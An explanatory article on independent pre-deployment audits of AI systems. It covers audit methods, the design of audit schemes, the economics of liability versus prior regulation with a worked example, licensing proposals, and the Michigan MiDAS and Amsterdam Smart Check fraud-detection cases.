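# Independent Third-Party Audits of AI Systems Before Deployment

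## What an independent audit of an AI system checks

In an independent audit of an AI system, a body that neither built the system nor buys it, and has no stake in the result, examines the system or the organisation behind it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with written requirements (the audit criteria) and reports how far the evidence shows they are met. The company or public body being audited is the auditee. Accountants have long examined company books in this way, and outsiders also check aircraft, medicines and food.

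AI auditing began recently, with academics, journalists and campaign groups who tested systems from the outside, usually without the owner's help. Companies then started to hire auditors, and lawmakers began to require audits. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, the European Union requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires developers of the most capable AI models to undergo an annual audit. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, says an audit may make sense before a system goes live, at regular intervals, or after somebody raises a concern about harm. Only the first of these, a pre-deployment audit, can stop a faulty system before it reaches the people it would affect.

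### Who counts as a third party

People in the field classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study that catalogued 189 organisations involved in AI auditing and surveyed 152 people, defines these categories most strictly. A company's own team carries out a first-party audit, a contractor carries out a second-party one, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the auditee. The news organisation ProPublica was a third party in this sense when it analysed a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

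Few lawmakers use the terms this way. Where a law obliges a company to get an audit, the company often picks and pays the auditor, which makes the auditor a contractor. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines a second-party audit as one that a company commissions from somebody else. Yet it treats New York's law, under which employers commission their own audits, as an attempt at a third-party regime. In manufacturing, quality inspectors use "second party" to mean a customer who checks a supplier. In the broad sense, which has become the common one, an auditor is a third party if it is neither developer nor customer and has no stake in the result, even if the auditee pays the fee. An auditor that depends on the auditee's fees may still have a stake, and much of the design of audit schemes is an attempt to deal with this problem.

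Independence also comes in degrees. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, suggests looking at who chooses the systems, sets the questions and controls the release of the findings. An outside firm that controls none of these has little real independence. A contract also doesn't reveal every conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that reviews safety controls it earlier helped to design. The example is a good one, although Desai heads an audit firm and would gain from strict rules about who may audit.

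### What an audit is not

According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and the word "audit" in a law may refer only to a company's assessment of itself. People also use the term for several related activities.

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, a laboratory that finds a chatbot answers 83 of 100 medical questions correctly has evaluated it. An auditor would also need a rule for how many correct answers are enough, and would check whether the laboratory tested the version that patients will use.

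Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave. Bogen points out that the term covers two rather different exercises. One looks for harms that nobody foresaw and calls for a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods. The other checks whether a particular safeguard holds, which is better done by specialists following a fixed protocol. Either can supply evidence for an audit, but a red team that finds nothing may just have lacked time or skill.

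In an impact assessment, an organisation, usually the one that plans to build or use the system, records in advance whom the system could hurt and how. An auditor or certification body issues a certificate after a favourable result, and the certificate is only as reliable as the examination it is based on.

### Six things an auditor can examine

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists questions for an audit to answer. The first are whether the system suits its purpose and performs as its maker claims. Later questions cover data, controls, documentation and disclosure. An auditor can turn each question into a practical check.

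An auditor can check the training data, the examples from which a system learned, by drawing a few hundred records at random, tracing each to its origin and confirming that its label is right. The auditor can also compare each group's share of the data with its share of the people the system will be used on, because systems tend to work less well for groups that are underrepresented in the data.

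Auditors need to compare a system's errors across groups, because a single accuracy figure can hide who bears them. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group reoffend. The tool makes 20 mistakes per group, so it is 80% accurate in both. If all the mistakes in the first group are false alarms and all those in the second are misses, the tool has flagged 40% of the people in the first group who did not reoffend (20 of 50) and none in the second. This percentage is called the false positive rate. ProPublica compared it across races for one such tool and found it higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The US standards institute NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2002 and also found gaps in accuracy by race and gender. Auditors of hiring tools often use a cruder measure, the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool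 selects people from each group, regardless of whether the selections were right.

An auditor can test security by logging in with an ordinary employee's account and trying to copy out the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

An audit checks the system's documentation. A simple test is to have an engineer who did not work on the system try to reproduce the reported results from the documentation. If the engineer cannot, or if the documentation describes a version that the company has since replaced, much of the other evidence is in doubt too.

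Human oversight is harder to examine from documents alone. Many organisations promise that a person reviews each automated recommendation. An auditor can test this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to a trial run and counting how many the reviewers catch. Groves argues that an audit has to cover how the system affects the behaviour of the staff around it, because a system that looks fair in a laboratory may still discriminate once people use it in a particular setting.

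Finally, the auditor checks the organisation's own controls, meaning its rules about who must approve what. The auditor picks some past releases and looks for the approval that company policy requires, dated before the release and naming someone with the power to refuse. At an AI developer, the auditor can also compare the logs of computing use with the list of models the company says it trained. A large unexplained block of computing may be a model missing from that list. Brundage and colleagues think these organisational checks are indispensable for the most advanced developers. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and an auditor who tests one component and draws conclusions about the whole has made what they call an abstraction error.

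### The steps of an audit

A hospital network might require an independent audit before buying a company's software for ranking emergency patients by urgency.

An audit begins with a decision about which version of the software, which hospitals and which risks to cover. Bogen describes a range from open exploration, where the auditor looks for any harm, to a single measurement against a fixed threshold. Narrow audits produce clear answers that people act on, but they miss whatever lies outside the question. Customers may also mistake a favourable report on one feature for an endorsement of the whole product, a risk that Desai raises too.

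Next, the parties set the criteria. For example, they might require that, in every age group, the software rank as non-urgent no more than 2 in 100 of the patients who turn out to need intensive care. An auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the results can pass nearly any system. Bogen insists that the acceptable range be written down before the test.

The auditor then gathers evidence from tests, records and interviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents prototype tools for this stage, including a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each point in the system's life, questions that ask each of those people whether they did their part, and a rubric for grading both the process and its outcome. The interviews matter because an organization can have a written policy that nobody follows.

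A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with one criterion, for example that the software wrongly ranked 5 in 100 of the oldest patients when the limit was 2. The auditee should get a chance to correct factual mistakes at this point, though Brundage and colleagues warn against letting it influence the conclusions. The auditor then uses the findings to form an opinion, which gives an overall judgement and states how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence for audits of AI developers. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, which they say nobody can yet do. Readers tend to assume the highest level whatever the actual one. Accountants call this the expectations gap, because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when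 the auditor's task was narrower.

Publication may mean giving the full report to the company's board and perhaps the regulator, and a shorter version to everyone else. Follow-up is the step most easily skipped. Someone has to check that the company fixed the fault without causing a new one, and someone must also withdraw the opinion once it no longer applies. Developers change their systems constantly, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each opinion to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when they no longer hold.

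### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor can question a model and read its answers, as a customer does. Most outside testers of AI get no more than this. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its written intermediate reasoning or the probabilities it gave to alternative answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. An auditor can also test a version of the model with few safeguards, since it is hard to measure how much a model knows about dangerous chemistry if it refuses to discuss the subject.

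Auditors can also examine documents and interview people. Board minutes, incident reports and approval emails show how a company made a decision, and a private interview may bring out what the emails omit. Companies have real secrets to protect, but auditors can often address this concern by reading sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, audits commonly fail for lack of access. Auditors told the Ada Lovelace researchers that getting data was their greatest obstacle, and Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes how some companies used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from collecting it. To test how much each extra degree of access helps, researchers have run several experiments in which auditors look for a planted flaw.

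### The parties and the seven design questions

An audit involves several parties besides the auditor and the auditee. Standard setters, such as NIST and the international standards body ISO, write criteria or methods. An accreditor examines the auditors themselves and can bar bad ones. The computer scientist Deborah Raji has proposed a national oversight board to do this for AI auditors, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done it in American finance since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A regulator enforces legal requirements. The affected public, such as job applicants, patients and benefit claimants, has the most to lose from a poor audit and usually has no say in it.

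How these parties fit together varies widely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health and finds no common model. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to bring accountability and that their institutional design needs sustained attention. O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, add that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Seven questions cover most of the differences between schemes.

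1. Who writes the criteria? The choice involves values as well as technique, because a standard for bias audits may have to state how much difference between groups is tolerable. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) records industry's dominance in this work, and also a humbler barrier: buying the published standards that commenters cited would cost more than $1,700.
2. Who chooses the auditor? A company with a free choice can shop for a lenient one.
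3. Who pays? Usually the auditee does, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be gentle. A regulator or a common fund could pay instead.
4. What access does the auditor get, and can the auditee refuse it?
5. When does the audit happen? Before release the auditor has to predict how people will use the system. Afterwards there is real use to study, and perhaps real damage.
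6. What does the public get to read? It could be the full report, a summary, a bare pass or nothing. Without the scope and the method, outsiders cannot compare two audits or judge either.
7. What follows a bad result? The developer may have to hold the system back, repair it, or merely disclose the result. This question extends to the auditor, who may have given false assurance, a favourable result for a system that did not deserve it. Somebody must then bear the loss. Financial auditors can be liable, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it had approved the books of the energy company Enron.

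A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of New York's hiring law illustrates. In 2023 and early 2024, the institute and the research group Data & Society interviewed auditors and other experts on the law. Groves credits the law with creating a standard test that auditors could apply, and some companies adopted broader responsible practices because of it. But the law attached almost no consequences to an audit's result: an employer had to publish it but could keep using a biased tool. The definition of which tools counted was also narrow and easy to evade, and the researchers could identify only about 20 employers that had published an audit. Groves makes six recommendations, none of which addresses who pays the auditor: clear definitions of the systems in scope, standards of practice for auditors, a legal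 route to the data, measures that capture the actual risk, consequences that improve matters for the people affected, and penalties large enough that companies do not treat them as a business cost.

### Can audits begin before the standards exist?

The NTIA requested public comment on AI accountability in 2023. Its *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible yet, with no agreed criteria for much of what an auditor would examine.

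Some commenters wanted standards to come before audits. The accounting firm PwC wrote that without generally accepted standards, readers can't tell for certain from the word "audit" how much work was done, what it covered, how much assurance it provides or what qualifications the auditor had. BSA, a trade association of software companies, expected that without common standards, auditors would use different benchmarks and the quality of their work would vary widely. Some of these commenters would be audited themselves and might welcome a delay, but Open MIC, which works with investors, was also worried. It feared that companies would use loose audits to look responsible without much effort, a practice critics call audit-washing, and it wanted standards to be mandatory.

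The comments on the other side focused more on the harm of waiting than on method. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, wrote that self-certification could not protect workers or consumers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, warned against letting AI become "another age of self-regulation".

The agency's position was closer to the second group's. In its *Recommendations* (2024), NTIA notes that audits were already under way while standards were still being developed, and asks auditors without an agreed standard to disclose their methods so that others can check them. It concedes that the field was too immature for mandatory audits of every high-risk system and that some requirements might have to be delayed, but it expects requirements to help the field mature faster.

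The argument for "standards first" is stronger against broad verdicts of safety than against checking a company's claims, which resolves part of the disagreement. An auditor can check a claim without an outside standard because the claim supplies the criterion. If a developer advertises 95% accuracy for a stated use, an auditor can measure it. The auditor does need a norm to judge whether 95% is good enough, or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Technical standards may never provide one. The NTIA observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of value and often publish ways to measure a risk without a limit on it, so the law has to set one. ISO standards also take about three years to write, a long time in AI.

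Policy has since moved ahead, though the dispute remains unresolved. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* still called it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the main American framework for managing AI risk, published by NIST in 2023, remains voluntary. State lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding rules. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safety controls. According to Desai, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, or what independence requires.

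## The argument for checking before release instead of punishing afterwards

Audits cost money and can delay a product. A government could avoid both problems by letting companies release what they like and making them pay for harm that follows, an approach called liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have.

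In theory, liability can make companies careful without any inspector. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend a dollar on safety whenever that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability), which is the right amount for society. A negligence rule has the same effect if courts require that level of care, because taking that care is then cheaper than paying damages. So anyone who wants checks before release has to show where this reasoning fails.

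### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of liability and regulation is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984). Shavell argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer. He had risks such as pollution and falling trees in mind, but all four factors matter for AI.

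One argument for liability is that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do. A regulator who writes one rule for everybody will demand too much of the safest companies and too little of the most dangerous, whereas liability lets whoever understands the particular risk decide how much care to take. With AI that is usually the developer, who knows what went into the training data, which tests the system failed and what early users complained about.

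An audit can reduce this problem because the auditor examines one particular system, so the demands on its developer can depend on what that system is like. How well this works depends on the auditor's access, and a developer who controls that access keeps much of the advantage of knowing more. But developers don't always know more about the risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that companies don't, and finds that regulation does better than liability when companies badly underestimate the danger. Similarly, an auditor who has examined twenty hiring tools may recognise a fault that each developer considers unlikely.

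A bigger problem for liability is that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost ten times its assets or a hundred times. For example, a start-up with five employees could sell triage software to hundreds of hospitals. Insurance helps if insurers can observe how careful companies are and charge careless ones more, but they need something like an audit to do that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurers can regulate AI developers only as far as the law makes those developers liable.

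Lawmakers could also hold the larger company that supplies the underlying model liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this and finds two opposing effects. Liability gives the supplier a direct reason to want more safety, but it reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. The supplier may pass the cost on through higher fees.

Victims may also never sue. Shavell points to harms that are hard to trace, appear years later, or are spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. When an AI agent acts for a user, a court may also struggle to establish who decided what. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes assigning fault by reconstructing how the person and the system planned the action, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better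 when the evidence needed to do this is missing. Developers can also argue that a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would accept this defence only for sophisticated tricks, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards. Even victims who sue may wait years, as people did after an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused them of fraud.

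Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. If only half of injurers ever pay, courts can set damages at twice the harm. This doesn't work against a company that couldn't afford the original amount.

Administrative cost mostly favours liability, because courts get involved only when somebody has suffered harm, while auditors have to examine harmless systems too. Shavell (2012) shows that this gives the negligence rule a built-in cost advantage over regulation. The expense of lawsuits reduces that advantage. By the estimates Shavell cites, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Estimates of the cost of AI audits are rough. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites a US Chamber of Commerce body that put it at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and another commenter who thought it modest next to the cost of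 developing the system. NTIA thinks that governments can reduce the cost, for example by sharing the work of writing audit standards or by letting auditors run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it.

### A worked example

Shavell's model makes it possible to weigh these factors against each other. A company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. Society wants to minimise

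cost of care + probability of accident × harm.

The company instead minimises

cost of care + probability of accident × chance of having to pay × (harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller).

Suppose an AI system has a defect with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million fix would cut that chance to 1%. The company has $40 million in assets and a 50% chance of being held liable if the harm occurs. (These numbers are invented.)

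| | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm the fix prevents | (10% − 1%) × 100 | 9.0 |
| Expected payments the fix saves the company | (10% − 1%) × 50% × 40 | 1.8 |
| Net gain from auditing a defective system | 70% × (9 − 3) − 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Net gain per system if 20% are defective | 20% × 70% × (9 − 3) − 0.5 | 0.34 |
| The same, allowing for false alarms | 0.34 − 80% × 5% × 5 | 0.14 |

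The $3 million fix is worth $9 million to society but only $1.8 million to the company. The company skips it only because it might escape liability and also could not pay the full $100 million. If it were certain to be held liable but still could not pay in full, the fix would save it $3.6 million. If it could pay in full but might still escape liability, the fix would save it $4.5 million. In either case, the company would spend the $3 million.

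If an audit costing $0.5 million finds the defect 70% of the time, and the company must fix what the auditor finds, society gains an average of $3.7 million per defective system after the audit fee. On a sound system it loses the fee, so the scheme breaks even when about 12% of systems are defective. At 20%, the average gain is $0.34 million per system audited.

Auditors also wrongly fail some sound systems. If they do this to 5% of sound systems, and each false alarm costs $5 million in delay and unnecessary work, the gain falls to only $0.14 million per system and the break-even point rises to about 17%. The size of the possible harm matters much more than the audit fee. If the possible harm were $1 billion and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be about $11.5 million per system. This suggests auditing the most dangerous systems and relying on the courts for most of the others.

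The example depends heavily on the company having to act on the audit's result. If the company can ignore the report, it still has only $1.8 million to gain from the fix and will still skip it, and society will also have paid for the audit.

### Why the two work better together

Prior checks and liability can work together, and governments usually apply both to dangerous activities. Shavell's model shows why. He considers parties who might cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who can't tell them apart. With regulation alone, the best rule would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability, where each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, lowers the best requirement to $70, because the threat of damages leads most parties to spend more than that anyway. The rule is needed only for the least dangerous parties, who would take slightly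 too little care under liability alone.

Liability can also be too weak to help. When Shavell reduces the assets to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50%, nobody does more than the rule requires, and the best requirement goes back up to $86.12. The AI company in the worked example faces liability for only a fifth of the harm it might cause, a smaller share than any party faces in Shavell's weak case. For companies like that, preventing harm has to depend mostly on the check before release.

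Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found a different reason to combine the two approaches. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), they show that negligence law can fail even if victims always sue and companies can always pay, because companies don't know how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes an accident less likely, and it makes a court less likely to hold the company liable if one happens. When a company knows roughly how much care a court will demand, a little extra care greatly reduces its risk of being held liable, so it tends to take more care than it should. When it has almost no idea, extra care hardly affects that risk, and it may take too little.

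In the 1987 version of the paper, Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, then a new technology with few precedents, as their example of deep uncertainty. AI seems to be in a similar position today. A legal minimum helps because it rules out the lowest guesses about what a court might accept, and companies respond by taking more care. The minimum should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, since liability pushes companies above the minimum. But where companies are already too cautious, a minimum makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that the argument needs one further assumption, which they consider mild.

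Both models assume a company that meets the minimum can still be sued. This is also the general rule in American law, and it's a reason to be wary of proposals to give certified AI companies legal protection.

An audit can also strengthen liability. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts in product cases already accept a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew. The paper compares AI safety logs with the radio receivers that tugboat operators could have used to hear storm warnings. The operators had a duty to use the receivers because they were available, regardless of industry custom. In the worked example, the company would fix the defect voluntarily if the audit report raised its chance of being held liable from 50% to above 83%. But a company that fears such evidence may prefer not to look for defects at all, which is an argument for making audits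 compulsory.

### Licensing high-risk AI

Legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) go further than a minimum standard. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, they propose that a high-risk system should be illegal until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They have in mind systems used in areas like hiring, education, credit and policing.

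Licensing matters mainly because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. At present, a regulator who can't tell whether a hiring tool discriminates usually has to leave it on the market. A licence rule would keep the tool off the market until the developer could show that it doesn't discriminate. The developer, who knows most about the product, would therefore have to reveal some of that knowledge before selling it. It would naturally choose the most flattering evidence, so someone independent would still have to test that evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale treat auditing as a critical first step towards a licence, and they want the public to see the developer's justification or at least a summary.

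Malgieri and Pasquale's most original argument concerns what happens when regulators act late. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued orders against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the orders were justified, but many people had come to depend on these systems and were distressed to lose them. The authority could therefore harm users either by leaving the products available or by taking them away. A check before release would avoid this problem for faults visible at launch, such as poor protection for children, but not for faults that appear only with use.

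A licence can also permit some uses of a technology and not others, instead of approving or rejecting the technology as a whole. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which a machine-learning system detected signs of Parkinson's disease from how people moved their mouse while using the search engine Bing. A regulator could license healthcare providers to use this for early diagnosis and refuse anyone who wanted to discriminate against the people it identified.

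Licensing every AI product at once would be unmanageable, so Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They suggest, for example, requiring evidence of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. They don't want to exempt small companies altogether, because a start-up whose software grades students can do serious damage. Licence fees could help fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees do at the US Food and Drug Administration.

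Malgieri and Pasquale admit that the European standards bodies they might rely on would need investment to deal with civil rights questions, that companies may challenge licences in American courts as restrictions on speech, and that someone still has to work out the grounds for refusing a licence and the resources required. "Appropriate" is also much easier to judge for a diagnostic tool than for a chatbot that people use for many purposes. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute nevertheless support licences for general-purpose systems, under a tiered federal scheme like the one proposed by US Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

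### Objections to checking first

One objection is that an audit goes out of date once the system changes. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a study in which ChatGPT became significantly worse at identifying prime numbers. They propose requiring continuing audits or licence renewals, much as older drivers have to show that they can still see well enough to drive. Repeated audits are right in principle but could get expensive. With the figures in the worked example, repeating the full audit after every update is worthwhile only if at least 17% of updates introduce a serious defect. Most updates probably don't, so it makes more sense to re-examine what has changed and save the full audit for major new versions.

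Unforeseen uses are harder to deal with. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk checks can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. An auditor can limit approval to named uses, but this helps little with a general-purpose model. If 20% of systems are defective, the audit in the example has to find at least 58% of the defects to be worth its cost, and an auditor who can't foresee how people will use the product may well fall short. The paper concludes that prevention alone is insufficient and that the law needs better remedies after harm has occurred. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside audits, which can still stop some defective systems from being released.

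Delaying a release also does harm, partly to people who would have benefited from the product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to argue in court that the benefits of AI, perhaps including a cure for cancer, outweigh even large risks. It replies that developers can't claim to predict the benefits accurately while insisting that the harms were impossible to foresee. This is a fair reply to a developer who wants to escape liability, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. In the worked example, a delay that costs society more than $140,000 per system wipes out the gain from auditing. If the possible harm is $1 billion, that threshold rises to about $11.5 million. Delay is therefore a strong objection to auditing every system, but a fairly weak one to auditing systems that could do enormous damage.

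Finally, a favourable result may make people complacent. The developer may stop looking for faults, and a hospital that would have run its own trial may decide not to. In the example, when 20% of systems are defective, about 7% of those that pass the audit still have the defect. If buyers take a pass as proof of safety, and this even slightly raises the chance that a missed defect causes harm, from 10% to a little over 12%, the audit does no good overall. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating how often their methods miss defects. Leaving the developer liable also helps, because it still has something to lose if the auditor was wrong.

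## Two fraud detection systems: Michigan's lawsuits and Amsterdam's cancelled pilot

Michigan and Amsterdam both built software to pick out people who might be wrongly claiming public benefits. Michigan's system issued fraud accusations from the start, and the resulting lawsuits lasted most of a decade. Amsterdam tested its system on past applications, tried it on new ones for a few months and then abandoned it.

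### How MiDAS found fraud

After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The audit therefore added to the pressure to automate. The findings Carr reports from it are about money the agency failed to recover, and none concern people it wrongly accused.

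The agency and its contractors began work on the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2011. From October 2013, it could find people guilty of fraud with no human involved. According to opinions of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS compared employers' records with claimants' reports and spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. For example, if a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no further income, MiDAS would have counted $500 of income for every week, including those for which she claimed benefits, and flagged the difference as possible fraud.

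The system then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. So did failing to return the form, according to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Yet Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation that leads to an overpayment, and an unreturned form is poor evidence of intent. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so some of the people it accused had claimed benefits as far back as 2007.

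A finding of fraud ended benefits immediately and brought penalties of four times the disputed amount. Most people learned of it only after the appeal deadline had passed, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The agency took money from their wages and tax refunds and didn't answer their calls. Carr reports that some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

The agency first re-examined 22,427 MiDAS cases and overturned 93% of them, FOX 17 (2016) reported. People usually quote that figure, but the rate was somewhat lower in a fuller review. The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

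The commonly cited figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused by MiDAS is also approximate, and matches an early estimate by the agency. The full review overturned about 44,000 findings, but some people had more than one, so the number of people was probably closer to 35,000, plus those who had already won appeals.

A reversal didn't always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. But three months earlier, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had linked averaged wages to 72% of the reversals up to then in cases that involved staff. It is therefore unclear how many people had been overpaid.

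### Ten years from accusation to compensation

Claimants sued the state in a 2015 class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. A separate federal lawsuit led the state to halt collections.

| Date | Event | Time since first findings |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS starts making automated fraud findings | |
| 2015 | Claimants file Bauserman; in August the agency stops automated findings | About 2 years |
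| December 2016 | The agency is refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2017 | A federal judge approves a halt to collections until staff review each case | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2017 | The agency completes its review and puts refunds at over $20.8 million | 3 years 10 months |
| April 2019 | Michigan's Supreme Court lets Bauserman proceed, but only for some claimants | 5 years 6 months |
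| July 2022 | The same court rules that they can seek damages from the state | 8 years 9 months |
| October 20, 2022 | The state announces a $20 million settlement | 9 years |
| January 29, 2024 | A judge gives final approval, with payments due by the end of March | 10 years 3 months |

The 2019 ruling limited the class eligible for compensation to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). MiDAS had been making findings for 17 months by then, so the people who lost money earliest got refunds at best. Bridge Michigan reported that the final class had about 3,200 people, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused. They received an average of about $6,250, before any legal fees. Their lawyer said this was more than they had lost, and that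 those who had suffered a traumatic event would get substantially more.

Michigan could afford to pay, so the main problem was another of Shavell's factors, that an injurer may escape a lawsuit. The officials in charge also escaped one. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in June 2023 a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the state's use of MiDAS but decided that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

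### Smart Check and its first tests

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the Dutch childcare benefits system. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's attempt to do better, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

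When somebody applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead, flagging fewer people but finding more of the applications with serious errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

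The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity. But the model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the habits of the staff who carried them out.

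The city then had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures, with these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
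| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants in the test data had nothing to investigate, against about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, it would have shown no bias by the city's chosen measure. Yet a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, against about 37% for a non-Dutch applicant. Better programming couldn't have fixed this, because the two measures can't both be equal across groups that differ in this way unless the model makes no false accusations.

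For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

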